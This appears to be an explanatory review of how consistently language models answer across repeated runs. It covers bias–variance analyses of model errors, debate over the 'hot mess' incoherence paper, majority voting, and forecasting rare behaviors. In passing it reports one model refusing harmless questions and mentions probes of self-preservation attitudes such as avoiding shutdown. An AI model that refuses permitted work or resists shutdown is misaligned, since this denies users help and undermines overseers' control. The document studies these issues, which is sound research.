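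Clearer instructions helped all three models, and GPT-5 the most. But Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues wrote them using the grading program's criteria, which also made the tasks easier. Kimi's whole gain came from its success rate on single runs, which rose from 51% to 56%. After one success, the clearer instructions made it no more likely to succeed twice more.

The retries raise a similar problem, because a model that may try up to five more times will succeed more often even if each attempt is just as random as before. It is more useful to compare retries with and without specific feedback about what went wrong. Retries with feedback helped every model more, which suggests that uncertainty about what the user wanted caused some of the failures.

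Refined plans helped GPT-5 and Kimi but not Claude, whose share dropped from 67% to 63% after the first round of refinement and almost recovered after the second. So inconsistency doesn't always come from changing strategy between runs, and fixing the plan doesn't always reduce it.

### Easy questions show the clearest improvement

Results on agent benchmarks can vary from run to run because of changing websites, slow windows and vague instructions, as well as the model's own variation. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) avoids these other causes by testing single questions without tools. Its 544 questions are simple for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. They are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants that change names, order or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times at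 its developer's default settings.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

A model fails the whole family if it gets even one of the 16 answers wrong, so small error rates add up quickly. When the five models only had to answer the same question correctly four times, their average fell from 96.9% to 95.5%. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the failures to get all 16 right came from variation between runs, and the other half came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Models also tended to fail on the same variant. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed one question, while the other three questions caused few errors.

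The difference between pass@4 and pass^4 on the same question is the chance that four runs include both right and wrong answers, so it isolates the variation between runs.

| Model | Right on one try | Mixed results in four runs | All 16 right in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 0.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 3.2% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 3.8% | 73.7% |
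| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 9.2% | 49.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 13.1% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 24.5% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 31.0% | 18.6% |

Across all 18 models, the less accurate ones almost always gave mixed results more often. Newer versions are also more consistent than the ones they replaced. Claude Fable 5.2 gave mixed results less than half as often as Fable 5.1, and GPT-6.2 Astra gave them in 0.4% of cases, compared with 3.1% for GPT-6 Astra. This is the best evidence that consistency has improved in the latest models. It fits the p(1 − p) argument, because all these models are right well over half the time, and above half, greater accuracy usually means less variance.

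The general pattern has exceptions. Claude Opus 5.5 was less reliable than the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5, largely because it refused to answer some harmless questions. Gemini 4 Neon was more reliable than Google's flagship model, Gemini 4 Carbon.

More reasoning often makes models more consistent, even though it involves more random draws. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra used an average of 14 reasoning tokens and gave mixed results in 7.2% of cases. At its highest tested effort, it used 204 tokens and gave mixed results in 0.4%. In both settings, it got 97.9% of the questions right at least once in four runs. The extra reasoning made its right answers far more dependable but hardly changed which questions it could answer.

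More reasoning doesn't improve consistency indefinitely. Gemini 4 Neon was about as consistent at low effort, where it used 787 tokens, as at its highest effort, where it used 9,852. Extra reasoning also helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. If a model misreads an image, thinking for longer may not correct the mistake.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that are hard for AI, keeping a question only if at least one of several models from the first half of 2026 or shortly before got it wrong at least once in four tries. Models are therefore probably more consistent on ordinary easy questions than these results suggest. Most of the 18 models in the final test came out after the questions were finished, so the selection has less effect on comparisons between them.

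### Questions of judgment

Consistency can also be a fault when a researcher uses a model to simulate people, because people give different answers to questions of judgment and the model's answers need the same spread. *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine cognition, measured how much answers varied among people and among repeated runs of a model at temperature 1. The models' variability was 72% of the human level for GPT-5.2, 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% for Gemma 4 and 10% for Claude Opus.

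These percentages don't show that a model is steadier than a person, because the human figure comes from many people with different opinions, while each model figure comes from one model answering repeatedly. A fairer comparison would be to ask the same person the same question several times, far enough apart that they forget their earlier answers.

The differences between the models are easier to interpret, and they don't follow capability. Gemini 3.1 Pro varied almost three times as much as Gemma 4, a family of smaller open models from the same company, while Claude Opus varied less than either. Training pushes good models toward the same response when a question has a right answer, but questions of judgment have no such common target, so variation on them may depend more on the developer's post-training choices.

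## When models err, how much of the error is variance?

A model that fails a task may fail in the same way on every run or in a different way each time. Hägele and colleagues measured which is more common, because a repeated failure could come from a wrong goal, while one that varies between runs looks more like an accident. They split a model's error into bias, which is the error of its average answer, and variance, which is the scatter of its runs around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

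Bias here means the part of a model's error that is consistent across samples. It has nothing to do with prejudice, and it covers far more than wrong goals. If a model has learned the wrong value for a physical constant and gives it in all 30 samples, all of that error is bias.

Hägele and colleagues first called their measure "incoherence", and the abstract on the ICLR website still uses that word. Readers took it to mean muddled thinking or a lack of goals. A team member, commenting on RobertM's LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence".

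### The two formulas

Take a multiple-choice question and write each run's answer as a list f, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other option. Write the correct answer as a list y in the same way, and let p_c be the share of runs that choose option c. The squared-error version of the split, based on what statisticians call the Brier score, is:

error = average over runs of Σ_c (y_c − f_c)²

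bias² = Σ_c (y_c − p_c)²

variance = average over runs of Σ_c (f_c − p_c)²

The error always equals bias² plus variance. Suppose a question has four options, and of the 30 runs, ten pick the right option, ten pick one wrong option and ten pick another. The shares p_c are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. Bias² is (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)², or 0.67. When every run picks one option, variance simplifies to 1 − Σ p_c², which here is 1 − 3/9, or 0.67. Half of the error is therefore variance. The table adds two more cases.

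| 30 answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence (squared error) | Error-incoherence (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on one wrong option | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 right, 10 on each of two wrong options | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| 27 right, 3 on one wrong option | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 1.00 |

The last column uses the formula behind most of the paper's main results. It replaces squared distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

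error = average over runs of −ln f(right option)

bias² = −ln f̄(right option)

variance = average over runs of Σ_c f̄(c) ln(f̄(c) / f(c))

Here f̄ is the geometric mean of the runs' probabilities for each option, rescaled so that the options add up to one. This means averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and converting the result back to a probability. The logarithm of zero is negative infinity, so Hägele and colleagues first add 10^−12 to every probability. The loss is then 27.6 nats for a wrong answer and almost zero for a right one.

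This choice has a large side effect, because the geometric mean of such answers puts nearly all its weight on the most common one, as Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) show in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. If that answer is right, the bias almost disappears, and the formula counts nearly all of the error as variance. A model that is right in 27 of 30 runs scores 1.00, and one that is right in 16 of 30, with the other 14 on a single wrong option, still scores 0.99. When eight of nine answers fall on the same wrong option and the ninth is right, the score is 0.125.

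Hägele and colleagues report that the squared-error formula gives similar trends. They also tried scoring each answer as right or wrong, but then the variances can't be added across questions, because departing from the usual answer reduces the error when the usual answer is wrong.

For a whole benchmark, the share of error due to variance is the sum of the variance on all the questions divided by the total error, so questions on which the model makes more errors count for more.

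### A better model can score as more incoherent

Many tasks have only two outcomes. Suppose a program passes a test with probability p, and score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The target is 1 and the average result is p, so:

error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that passes 20% of the time scores 0.2, and one that passes 90% of the time scores 0.9. The better model varies less from run to run, with a variance of 0.09 compared with 0.16 for the weaker model, but it scores as more incoherent because its total error is much smaller.

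Over many tests, the error-incoherence is

Σ p_i(1 − p_i) / Σ (1 − p_i)

which is an average of the pass rates, with each test weighted by how often the model fails it. This average doesn't have to rise with accuracy. A model that passes each of two tests half the time has an accuracy of 50% and an error-incoherence of 0.5. If a better model always passes one test and passes the other 20% of the time, its accuracy is 60%, but its error-incoherence is only 0.2, because the test it never fails has no weight. A third model that passes both tests 90% of the time scores 0.9.

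The measure therefore shows whether a model fails a task always or only sometimes, but not its overall error rate. RobertM gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which hardly ever errs but is still almost perfectly "incoherent".

### How the experiments worked

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the open Qwen3 family in sizes up to 32 billion parameters.

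| Task | Repetitions | What differed between runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), multiple choice | 30 per question: 3 samples with each of 10 sets of worked examples | Sampling and the examples in the prompt |
| SWE-bench Verified, 500 repairs to real software | 30 per task | Sampling |
| Questions about AI risk, such as whether a model wants to avoid shutdown | 30 per question | Sampling |

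On the two exams, variance includes the effect of changing the prompt as well as that of the random draw. The MMLU test was limited to 100 questions per subject, 5,700 in all.

The Qwen3 models answered the exams with a letter, while in the paper's main charts the Anthropic and OpenAI models gave a probability for each option. A model that reports probabilities of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10% on every run has no variance, so all its error is bias, even though letters drawn from those probabilities would often differ between runs. The levels for the two groups of models are therefore not comparable, although the trends within each group are. A check with ordinary letter answers gave the same qualitative results.

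On SWE-bench, an agent with command-line access tries to fix a reported bug, and unit tests check the fix. Error is the share of unit tests that fail, so the pass-rate formula applies exactly. Each run had a limit of 250 messages and one hour. A run that reached the limit counted as if the agent had left the code unchanged.

The safety questions came from an earlier collection written to probe attitudes such as self-preservation. The models answered them both in multiple-choice form, with one option labeled as the desired answer, and in their own words. Free answers have no single target to measure bias against, so Hägele and colleagues measured only their scatter. To do this, they used a text-embedding model to convert each final answer into a list of numbers, with similar meanings producing similar lists.

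### Longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors

They first sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average, divided them into equal-sized groups, and calculated the error-incoherence of each group. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every model they tested on GPQA. It also rose on SWE-bench, where they counted actions instead of reasoning tokens. O3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest there and rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose less. The Qwen3 models of different sizes had almost the same error-incoherence at a given length, even though the larger ones got more questions right.

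The safety questions are weaker evidence. For the multiple-choice form, Hägele and colleagues show only the question sets with a noticeable trend, so agreement among them is unsurprising. They show all the sets for the free-form answers, where scatter increased with length, with a few exceptions. But embeddings also partly reflect wording, so some of that scatter may come from differences in phrasing.

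A mistake is variance only if it changes from run to run. One commenter under RobertM's post was therefore wrong to call the whole result obvious on the grounds that harder questions lead to more mistakes and mistakes are variance. One might even expect the opposite from the pass-rate formula, because models are less accurate on the questions they reason about longest, and for a single pass/fail question a lower pass rate means lower error-incoherence.

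The result makes sense if the errors are distributed differently in the two groups. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 quick questions right on every run and the other 5 wrong on every run, perhaps because they contain a trap or the answer key is mistaken. Its accuracy is 95% and its error-incoherence is 0. Now suppose it answers each of 100 slow two-option questions correctly on 60% of runs. Its accuracy is 60% and its error-incoherence is 0.6. If this explanation is right, models mostly miss quick questions by repeating the same wrong answer, and slow ones because their answers vary between runs.

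### Does the length cause the inconsistency?

Length could be a symptom of indecision. A model that is split between two options will probably write more before picking one, and also pick differently on different runs. To separate length from difficulty, Hägele and colleagues divided the answers to each question at their median length, so that both halves contained the same questions. They did the same with the number of actions for each SWE-bench task. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half.

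Two sets of answers can be equally accurate and still differ in this way. Suppose a question has four options and the model's 30 answers divide as follows:

| Answers | On the right option | On wrong options | Error | Error-incoherence (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 shorter | 6 | 9 on one option | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 15 longer | 6 | 3 on each of three options | 1.2 | 0.6 |

A second critic on LessWrong proposed an explanation that would account for this pattern. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two options look plausible, while a long argument can make a case for almost any of them. Longer answers would then be more spread out whoever wrote them, and the result would reflect the exam questions rather than the language models. The split at the median can't rule this out.

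The explanation fits SWE-bench less well. A unit test can only pass or fail, so there are no additional wrong options. If the average pass rate is the same in both halves, higher error-incoherence in the longer half means that shorter runs tend to fail the same tests every time, while longer runs tend to fail different ones. A version of the argument may still apply, since a longer repair usually changes more code and can break it in more ways. The message limit may also add variance to the longer half, because some long runs reach it and count as no repair while others succeed.

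The reasoning budgets come closest to a real experiment on length, because the experimenters chose how much the models reasoned. They used the low, medium and high settings of the OpenAI models and budgets of about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4. Larger budgets improved accuracy on GPQA. They also slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

Larger reasoning budgets did not make answers more erratic, as they should have if long reasoning were itself the cause. The much later result for GPT-6.2 Astra is consistent with this, since the model gave mixed results far less often at high effort than at low effort. The best explanation is therefore that some uncertainty in a particular run makes it both longer and less predictable. A long chain of thought would then be a sign of unpredictability rather than its cause, so cutting it short would probably not help.

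Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets help because they give a model room to notice and correct its errors, much as averaging several answers does. They looked for signs of this by counting how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" per token of reasoning. The rate had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, and on MMLU a higher rate went with higher error-incoherence. Frequent "Waits" may be another sign of indecision.

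Reasoning can also leave bias in place. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) had models answer questions immediately and then again after full reasoning. When Qwen3-8B's immediate answer was wrong, the model gave the same wrong answer after reasoning in 26% of cases on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and in 62% of cases on MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories. For a much larger Qwen3 model, the rates were 32% and 59%. Longer reasoning therefore corrects many initial errors, but the share varies greatly by task.

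Another LessWrong post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, predicts that most of the inconsistency in long runs comes from fading context, where an important instruction read early on has little influence on the agent after thousands of tokens of other work. If so, repeating the instruction just before the decision should prevent the failure. The post suggests this test but doesn't carry it out. The idea is more plausible for long coding tasks than for exam questions of a few lines.

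Even after these objections, the association with length is still the paper's strongest result. It appears in several models and on very different tasks, and in a revised blog post Hägele and colleagues call it their most robust finding. But the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that reasoning longer makes a given model's errors less consistent.

### Do larger models make less consistent errors?

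The results on model size are mixed. Hägele and colleagues divided the MMLU questions into five groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, as a stand-in for difficulty. Accuracy improved with size in every group, and fastest in the hardest. Error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Results on GPQA were similar.

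To explain the difference, they fitted separate power laws to bias and variance. Both fell as the models grew. Bias fell at similar rates in all the groups, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions than on easy ones. Suppose that bias² and variance on hard questions are both 0.30 at 1 billion parameters, and that bias² scales as N^−0.3 and variance as N^−0.2, where N is the number of parameters.

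| Parameters | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 32 billion | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.59 |

These invented numbers show how error incoherence can rise even when variance falls. The larger model has half the variance of the smaller one, and it scores as more incoherent only because its bias has fallen even further.

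Hägele and colleagues repeated the analysis with Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. These aren't reasoning models, so the team had to prompt them to think step by step. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size in Gemma 3, as in Qwen3, but not in Llama 3. On the hardest GPQA questions, it tended to rise in all three families, with some differences between the two formulas. Those differences come from answers the grading program couldn't read, which it treated as equal probabilities for all four options. The KL formula gives such an answer a much smaller error (1.4 nats) than a wrong letter (27.6 nats).

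According to the paper's abstract, larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM calls this selective emphasis, because in most of the experiments error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. For Gemma 3, it fell in four of the five question groups and rose slightly in the hardest. RobertM thinks the upward slopes for Qwen3 look like noise.

A commenter replied that the result for the hardest group of questions continues a steady trend and shouldn't be treated as an exception. As models get larger, error-incoherence falls steeply on the easiest questions, falls less steeply on harder ones, and rises on the hardest. If the trend continues, the commenter argued, error-incoherence would rise more clearly on questions harder than those in MMLU, which are the ones that matter for predicting how future models will fail. This is a fair reading of the data, but difficulty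 is relative to the model. As models improve, today's hard questions become easy, and error-incoherence falls on easy questions.

Sohl-Dickstein defended the paper in the same discussion. The balance of evidence depends on how one weighs the experiments, and two of the three in the paper's main figure on size show a clear positive relation. Sohl-Dickstein concluded only that more intelligent models do not consistently make more coherent errors on a fixed task. The revised blog post likewise calls the relationship "inconsistent".

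That conclusion is right, but the count of two out of three is weaker evidence than it seems. One of the two is the 2023 survey of people's opinions, and the other is a toy experiment without random token sampling. Only the third, which had the mixed result, measures how real language models vary from run to run.

### Other measures of the same answers

Graham and colleagues went back to the original data and calculated four other measures of inconsistency:

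- the entropy of a model's answers to each question
- self-disagreement, how often two answers to the same question differ
- flip rate, how often an answer differs from the model's most common one
- lapse rate, how often the model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right

All four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. This was true on the full GPQA set, on its hardest fifth, and on the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, where error-incoherence had gone up in Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

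Error-incoherence can rise while answers become steadier. Suppose a test has 100 two-option questions. A small model gets the same 40 wrong on every run and answers each of the other 60 correctly 80% of the time. A large model gets the same 5 wrong on every run and answers each of the other 95 correctly 90% of the time.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48% | 85.5% |
| Flip rate | 12% | 9.5% |
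| Error-incoherence (squared error) | 0.18 | 0.59 |

The large model changes its answers less often than the small one, but its error-incoherence is three times as high. The 40 questions that the small model always gets wrong add a lot of bias, which keeps its error-incoherence low. The large model lacks most of that bias.

Graham and colleagues argue that this effect alone could produce the paper's main trend. It probably accounts for much of the rise on hard questions. But it doesn't make a rise inevitable, so their statement that the ratio climbs toward 1 as accuracy improves is too strong. On easy questions, accuracy improved with size and the ratio fell, presumably because the large models made their few remaining errors every time.

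The two analyses are compatible, because both the fits by Hägele and colleagues and the four measures show variance falling as models grow. The absolute measures are the relevant ones for a user who wants to know whether a larger model will give the same answer tomorrow, and larger models do better on them on these benchmarks. Error-incoherence instead measures what share of the remaining errors would change on another try. On hard questions, that share was stable or rose slightly with size in most of these models.

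### The synthetic optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of their own to imitate an optimizer, a program that searches for the lowest point of a function. They wanted to know which a model learns faster, what to aim for or how to get there reliably. The function is a bowl in four dimensions:

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

The point b is the bottom of the bowl, and the matrix A sets its shape, which curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. A hand-written program descended from 20,000 random points, taking 4,096 fixed-length steps from each. Networks with between 47 thousand and 5 million parameters then learned to predict each step from the current position. Positions and steps were written as digits, so the task was next-token prediction, as in a language model.

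The researchers tested each trained network by having it take 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Bias is the distance from the average end point to b, and variance is the scatter of the end points around their average. Error-incoherence rose with the number of steps in networks of every size, but it leveled off in the smaller networks when they could no longer follow the path and stopped making progress. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so the largest network's error was mostly variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it over many steps.

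However, the networks used greedy decoding, so all of this variance comes from differences between starting points, not from sampled tokens. If the team had measured variance by repeating the same task, as they did on SWE-bench, it would have been zero.

Variance across starting points can hide a consistent fault. For example, a network might descend a one-dimensional bowl with its bottom at 0 and always stop 0.1 short of it. Runs starting on the left would stop at −0.1, and runs starting on the right would stop at 0.1. If half the runs start on each side, the average end point is 0, so the bias is zero and the error-incoherence is 1, even though every run has the same fault and would repeat it exactly.

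The fixed step length may also matter. A program that always moves the same distance can't stop at the bottom of the bowl, so it keeps stepping back and forth across the bottom. Its end points would scatter around b and roughly average to b. A perfect imitator would show the same scatter, so its error would have some variance and almost no bias. The larger networks may therefore look variance-dominated partly because they copy the program more accurately. Comparing their error-incoherence with the program's own would show whether this is the case.

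RobertM objected that the small networks' bias comes from a lack of ability, not from pursuing a wrong goal, so the experiment offers almost no evidence about misaligned superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein replied that scaling trends in toy systems often hold up to large models, and that such measurements predict the errors of future systems better than thought experiments do. Trends in prediction loss have held over a very wide range of model sizes. But extrapolation requires measuring the same quantity in small and large models, and scatter across starting points is a different quantity from scatter across repeated runs.

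### Later models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have rerun the main experiments on newer models. The closest thing to a replication is the reanalysis by Graham and colleagues, which uses the original answers. Several studies from fall 2026 are relevant to parts of the question.

Graham and colleagues also ran a new test on 16 Anthropic and OpenAI models, from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5. They asked each model 175 short questions 20 times each. The questions had clear-cut or high-stakes answers, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. Another model then sorted the answers into positions that contradict one another. The models gave an average of 1.06 effective positions per question, and each model gave only one position on 71% to 94% of the questions. So newer models rarely contradict themselves when the question is clear. The test provides little evidence about the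 link with length, because the models reasoned briefly or not at all, and it doesn't divide errors into bias and variance.

Shen and Yao studied hard questions for which the most common of 20 answers was wrong. For each question, they calculated the share of wrong answers that chose the most common wrong option. On MMLU-Pro and a difficult subset of GPQA, this share was higher than random choice would produce, and it was higher in larger models and in reasoning models. Often all the wrong answers to a question were the same.

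This is evidence against the idea that capable models fail at random on hard questions. It doesn't directly contradict Hägele and colleagues, because choosing questions where the majority is wrong selects for high bias. The share also leaves out the right answers. If 11 of 20 answers are the same wrong option and 9 are right, the wrong answers are perfectly concentrated, but error-incoherence under squared error is still 0.45.

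*Same Place, Different Answer* (2026) found a persistent error in two recent models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7. The models' estimates of census figures for 30 small areas were inconsistent with their estimates for the parts that make up those areas. In single runs the typical mismatch was between 12% and 19%. The researchers then simulated models whose estimates were consistent apart from random noise, with as much noise as the real models showed from run to run. After averaging, none of the simulated models had a mismatch as large as the real ones. Most of this error is therefore bias, so asking the same model again would not remove it.

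## What do averaging and repeated use do to the variance?

Averaging several runs reduces the part of the error that differs between runs (variance) but keeps the part they share (bias). Suppose a bridge is 100 meters long, and a model's estimates of its length average 104 meters with a standard deviation of 6. The average of 36 independent estimates has a standard deviation of 1 meter, because the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. But the average is still about 4 meters too high, and more runs wouldn't correct that.

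For squared error, averaging E independent runs gives

error = bias² + variance / E

Hägele and colleagues tested this with o4-mini on the GPQA science questions. They collected 320 samples per question and averaged the model's probabilities for the answer options within ensembles of E samples. They compared ten non-overlapping ensembles at each size, which limited E to 32. As E grew, variance fell in proportion to 1/E, bias didn't change, and error-incoherence dropped.

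This result follows from the formula whenever the samples are independent, so the experiment is more a check than a discovery. It does show how much error-incoherence depends on the way people use a model. Suppose bias² and variance are both 0.30 for single runs:

| Runs averaged | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
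| 32 | 0.30 | 0.009 | 0.31 | 0.03 |

Every row uses the same model. Variance accounts for half the error in a single answer, but the error that remains after averaging 32 answers is almost all bias.

### Voting strengthens the favorite

Many answers, such as city names or computer programs, can't be averaged. Majority voting takes the most common answer instead. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this method for chains of thought in 2022 and called it self-consistency. The model reasons through a problem several times with sampling turned on, and the software keeps the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

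Suppose a question has two options and each run is right 60% of the time. Five runs have a correct majority if three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

If each run is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.317.

| Votes | Right, if each run is right 60% of the time | Right, if each run is right 40% of the time |
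|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to be selected, whether it is right or wrong. On a test where that answer is right for half the questions and wrong for the other half, accuracy would stay at 50% for any number of votes, although with 101 votes the selected answers would hardly ever change between runs.

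Voting therefore changes the bias, while averaging does not. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a question that the model gets right 40% of the time has a bias² of 0.36 and a variance of 0.24. With 101 votes, the variance falls to about 0.02 but bias² rises to about 0.96, so the total error rises from 0.60 to 0.98.

The result also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose the right answer still gets 40% of the runs, but three wrong answers get 20% each. The right answer is now the most common one, and a vote over five runs raises its chance of being chosen from 40% to 51% if ties are broken at random. Voting therefore helps on mathematics problems, which usually have one right answer and many possible wrong ones. It helps less when wrong runs tend to give the same answer, as Shen and Yao found they often do on hard questions.

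Voting can also do better than greedy decoding. GPT-3.5 gave the wrong name under greedy decoding in the question about the actress born in 1972, but a vote over enough samples would have picked the right one.

Researchers still build on the method, for example in *Fork-Think with Confidence*. The best models have less to gain, at least on easy questions, because voting can only change the result where runs disagree. On *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra almost never gave mixed results, so voting could hardly change its score. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often did, so voting has much more room to improve its score.

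### How much votes steady real models

Yang and colleagues measured how much majority-vote accuracy varies on science and mathematics exam questions at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9. In each of 100 trials, they drew 64 answers per question from a larger pool. The table gives the standard deviation in percentage points.

| Model | 1 vote | 3 votes | 8 votes | 16 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek reasoning model, 70B | 14.3 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
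| Llama assistant, 70B | 16.4 | 11.4 | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama base model, 70B | 27.8 | 19.5 | 13.2 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek reasoning model, 8B | 27.1 | 20.9 | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| Llama assistant, 8B | 31.5 | 24.6 | 17.3 | 12.9 |
| Llama base model, 8B | 36.4 | 29.8 | 20.4 | 14.1 |

A score over a whole exam could not vary by 36 points from run to run, so these numbers are presumably averages of the spread on each question. The spread on a single question can be at most 50 points.

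At both sizes, the reasoning model varies least and the base model most. Yang and colleagues call the branching factor a strong predictor of this variation. That holds among models of the same size. But the two reasoning models have the same branching factor, and the smaller one varies almost twice as much. Accuracy probably explains part of the gap, since a model that is nearly always right has little room to vary.

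Averaging 16 runs would divide each standard deviation by 4. Voting divided it by 4.5 for the large reasoning model but only by 2.4 for the small assistant. Voting needs fewer runs to give a stable result when a model gives one answer much more often than any other. If a model is right 90% of the time, five votes cut the standard deviation from 30 points to 9, but if it is right 60% of the time, they cut it only from 49 to 47. The large reasoning model therefore probably had one dominant answer on more of the questions.

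Yang and colleagues also conclude that extra votes barely improve performance once the branching factor is low. This is plausible, because voting doesn't help when a model's runs already agree. But their table gives spreads, not accuracies, so it doesn't test the claim.

### Actions that can't be taken back

Exam answers are easy to combine because they have no effect until they are counted, whereas an agent's actions change the world as it works. If one run in ten would pay an invoice into the wrong account, the agent can't make ten payments and then keep only the most common one. Hägele and colleagues call ensembling impractical for agents acting in the world, because their surroundings usually can't be reset and many actions are irreversible. They add that variance usually builds up over a sequence of actions when there is no way to correct errors.

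Some agents work in environments that can be copied. For example, a company can run a coding agent in ten separate copies of a program, test the results and adopt one. Choosing the result requires a good test more than a vote, because two correct fixes may have no lines of code in common.

An agent could also vote before each action by sampling several proposals for the next step and carrying out the most common one. Suppose a task has 200 steps, and at each step the agent has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the task. A single run succeeds 13% of the time. With three proposals per step, at least two would have to be wrong to ruin the task. That happens at about 0.03% of steps if the errors are independent, so the whole run succeeds 94% of the time.

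That is a best case. If the agent picks the wrong action 60% of the time at one of those steps, going with the majority of three votes raises the chance of taking it to 65%. Proposals also have to be comparable. Votes to approve or refuse a refund are easy to count, but ten drafts of an email will all differ. And voting on every step multiplies the cost of the run.

### Rare behavior in many runs

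Most use of AI involves repetition without any averaging. Every run takes effect, so a rare failure gets another chance each time. If a behavior has probability p in each run, the chance that it occurs at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a behavior has probability p = 0.1% on each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10% in 100 runs, 63% in 1,000 and more than 99.99% in 10,000. Users will eventually see the behavior even if the model is stable in the sense that p never changes.

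Tests that find no occurrences of a behavior give only limited reassurance. If 300 runs produce none, the 95% upper bound on the behavior's rate, p, is the value at which 300 clean runs would have a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives p = 1.0%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs approximates this bound, so ruling out a rate of one in a million at the same confidence level takes about three million clean runs. A behavior with a 1% rate could fail to appear in 300 runs and then occur about 10,000 times in a million uses.

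The formula assumes the same p for every run, but some requests are much more likely than others to bring out a behavior. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given request does so its elicitation probability. If p_i is the elicitation probability of request i, the chance that at least one of n requests produces the behavior is

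1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

This chance can be high even if no single request is dangerous. With 500,000 requests that each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance is over 99%. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments.

### Forecasting the worst request

Jones and colleagues wanted to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. A single output shows only whether the behavior occurred, while an elicitation probability shows how likely it was, so even a test without failures contains information about the risk.

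Their method estimates the elicitation probability p of each test request and converts it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed it. They then extend the line to predict the score of the riskiest request in a much larger set. The line implies that −ln p for the riskiest request shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

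Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests typically has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is two thirds of its earlier value. The forecast continues at the same rate:

| Number of requests | −ln p of the riskiest | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
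| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

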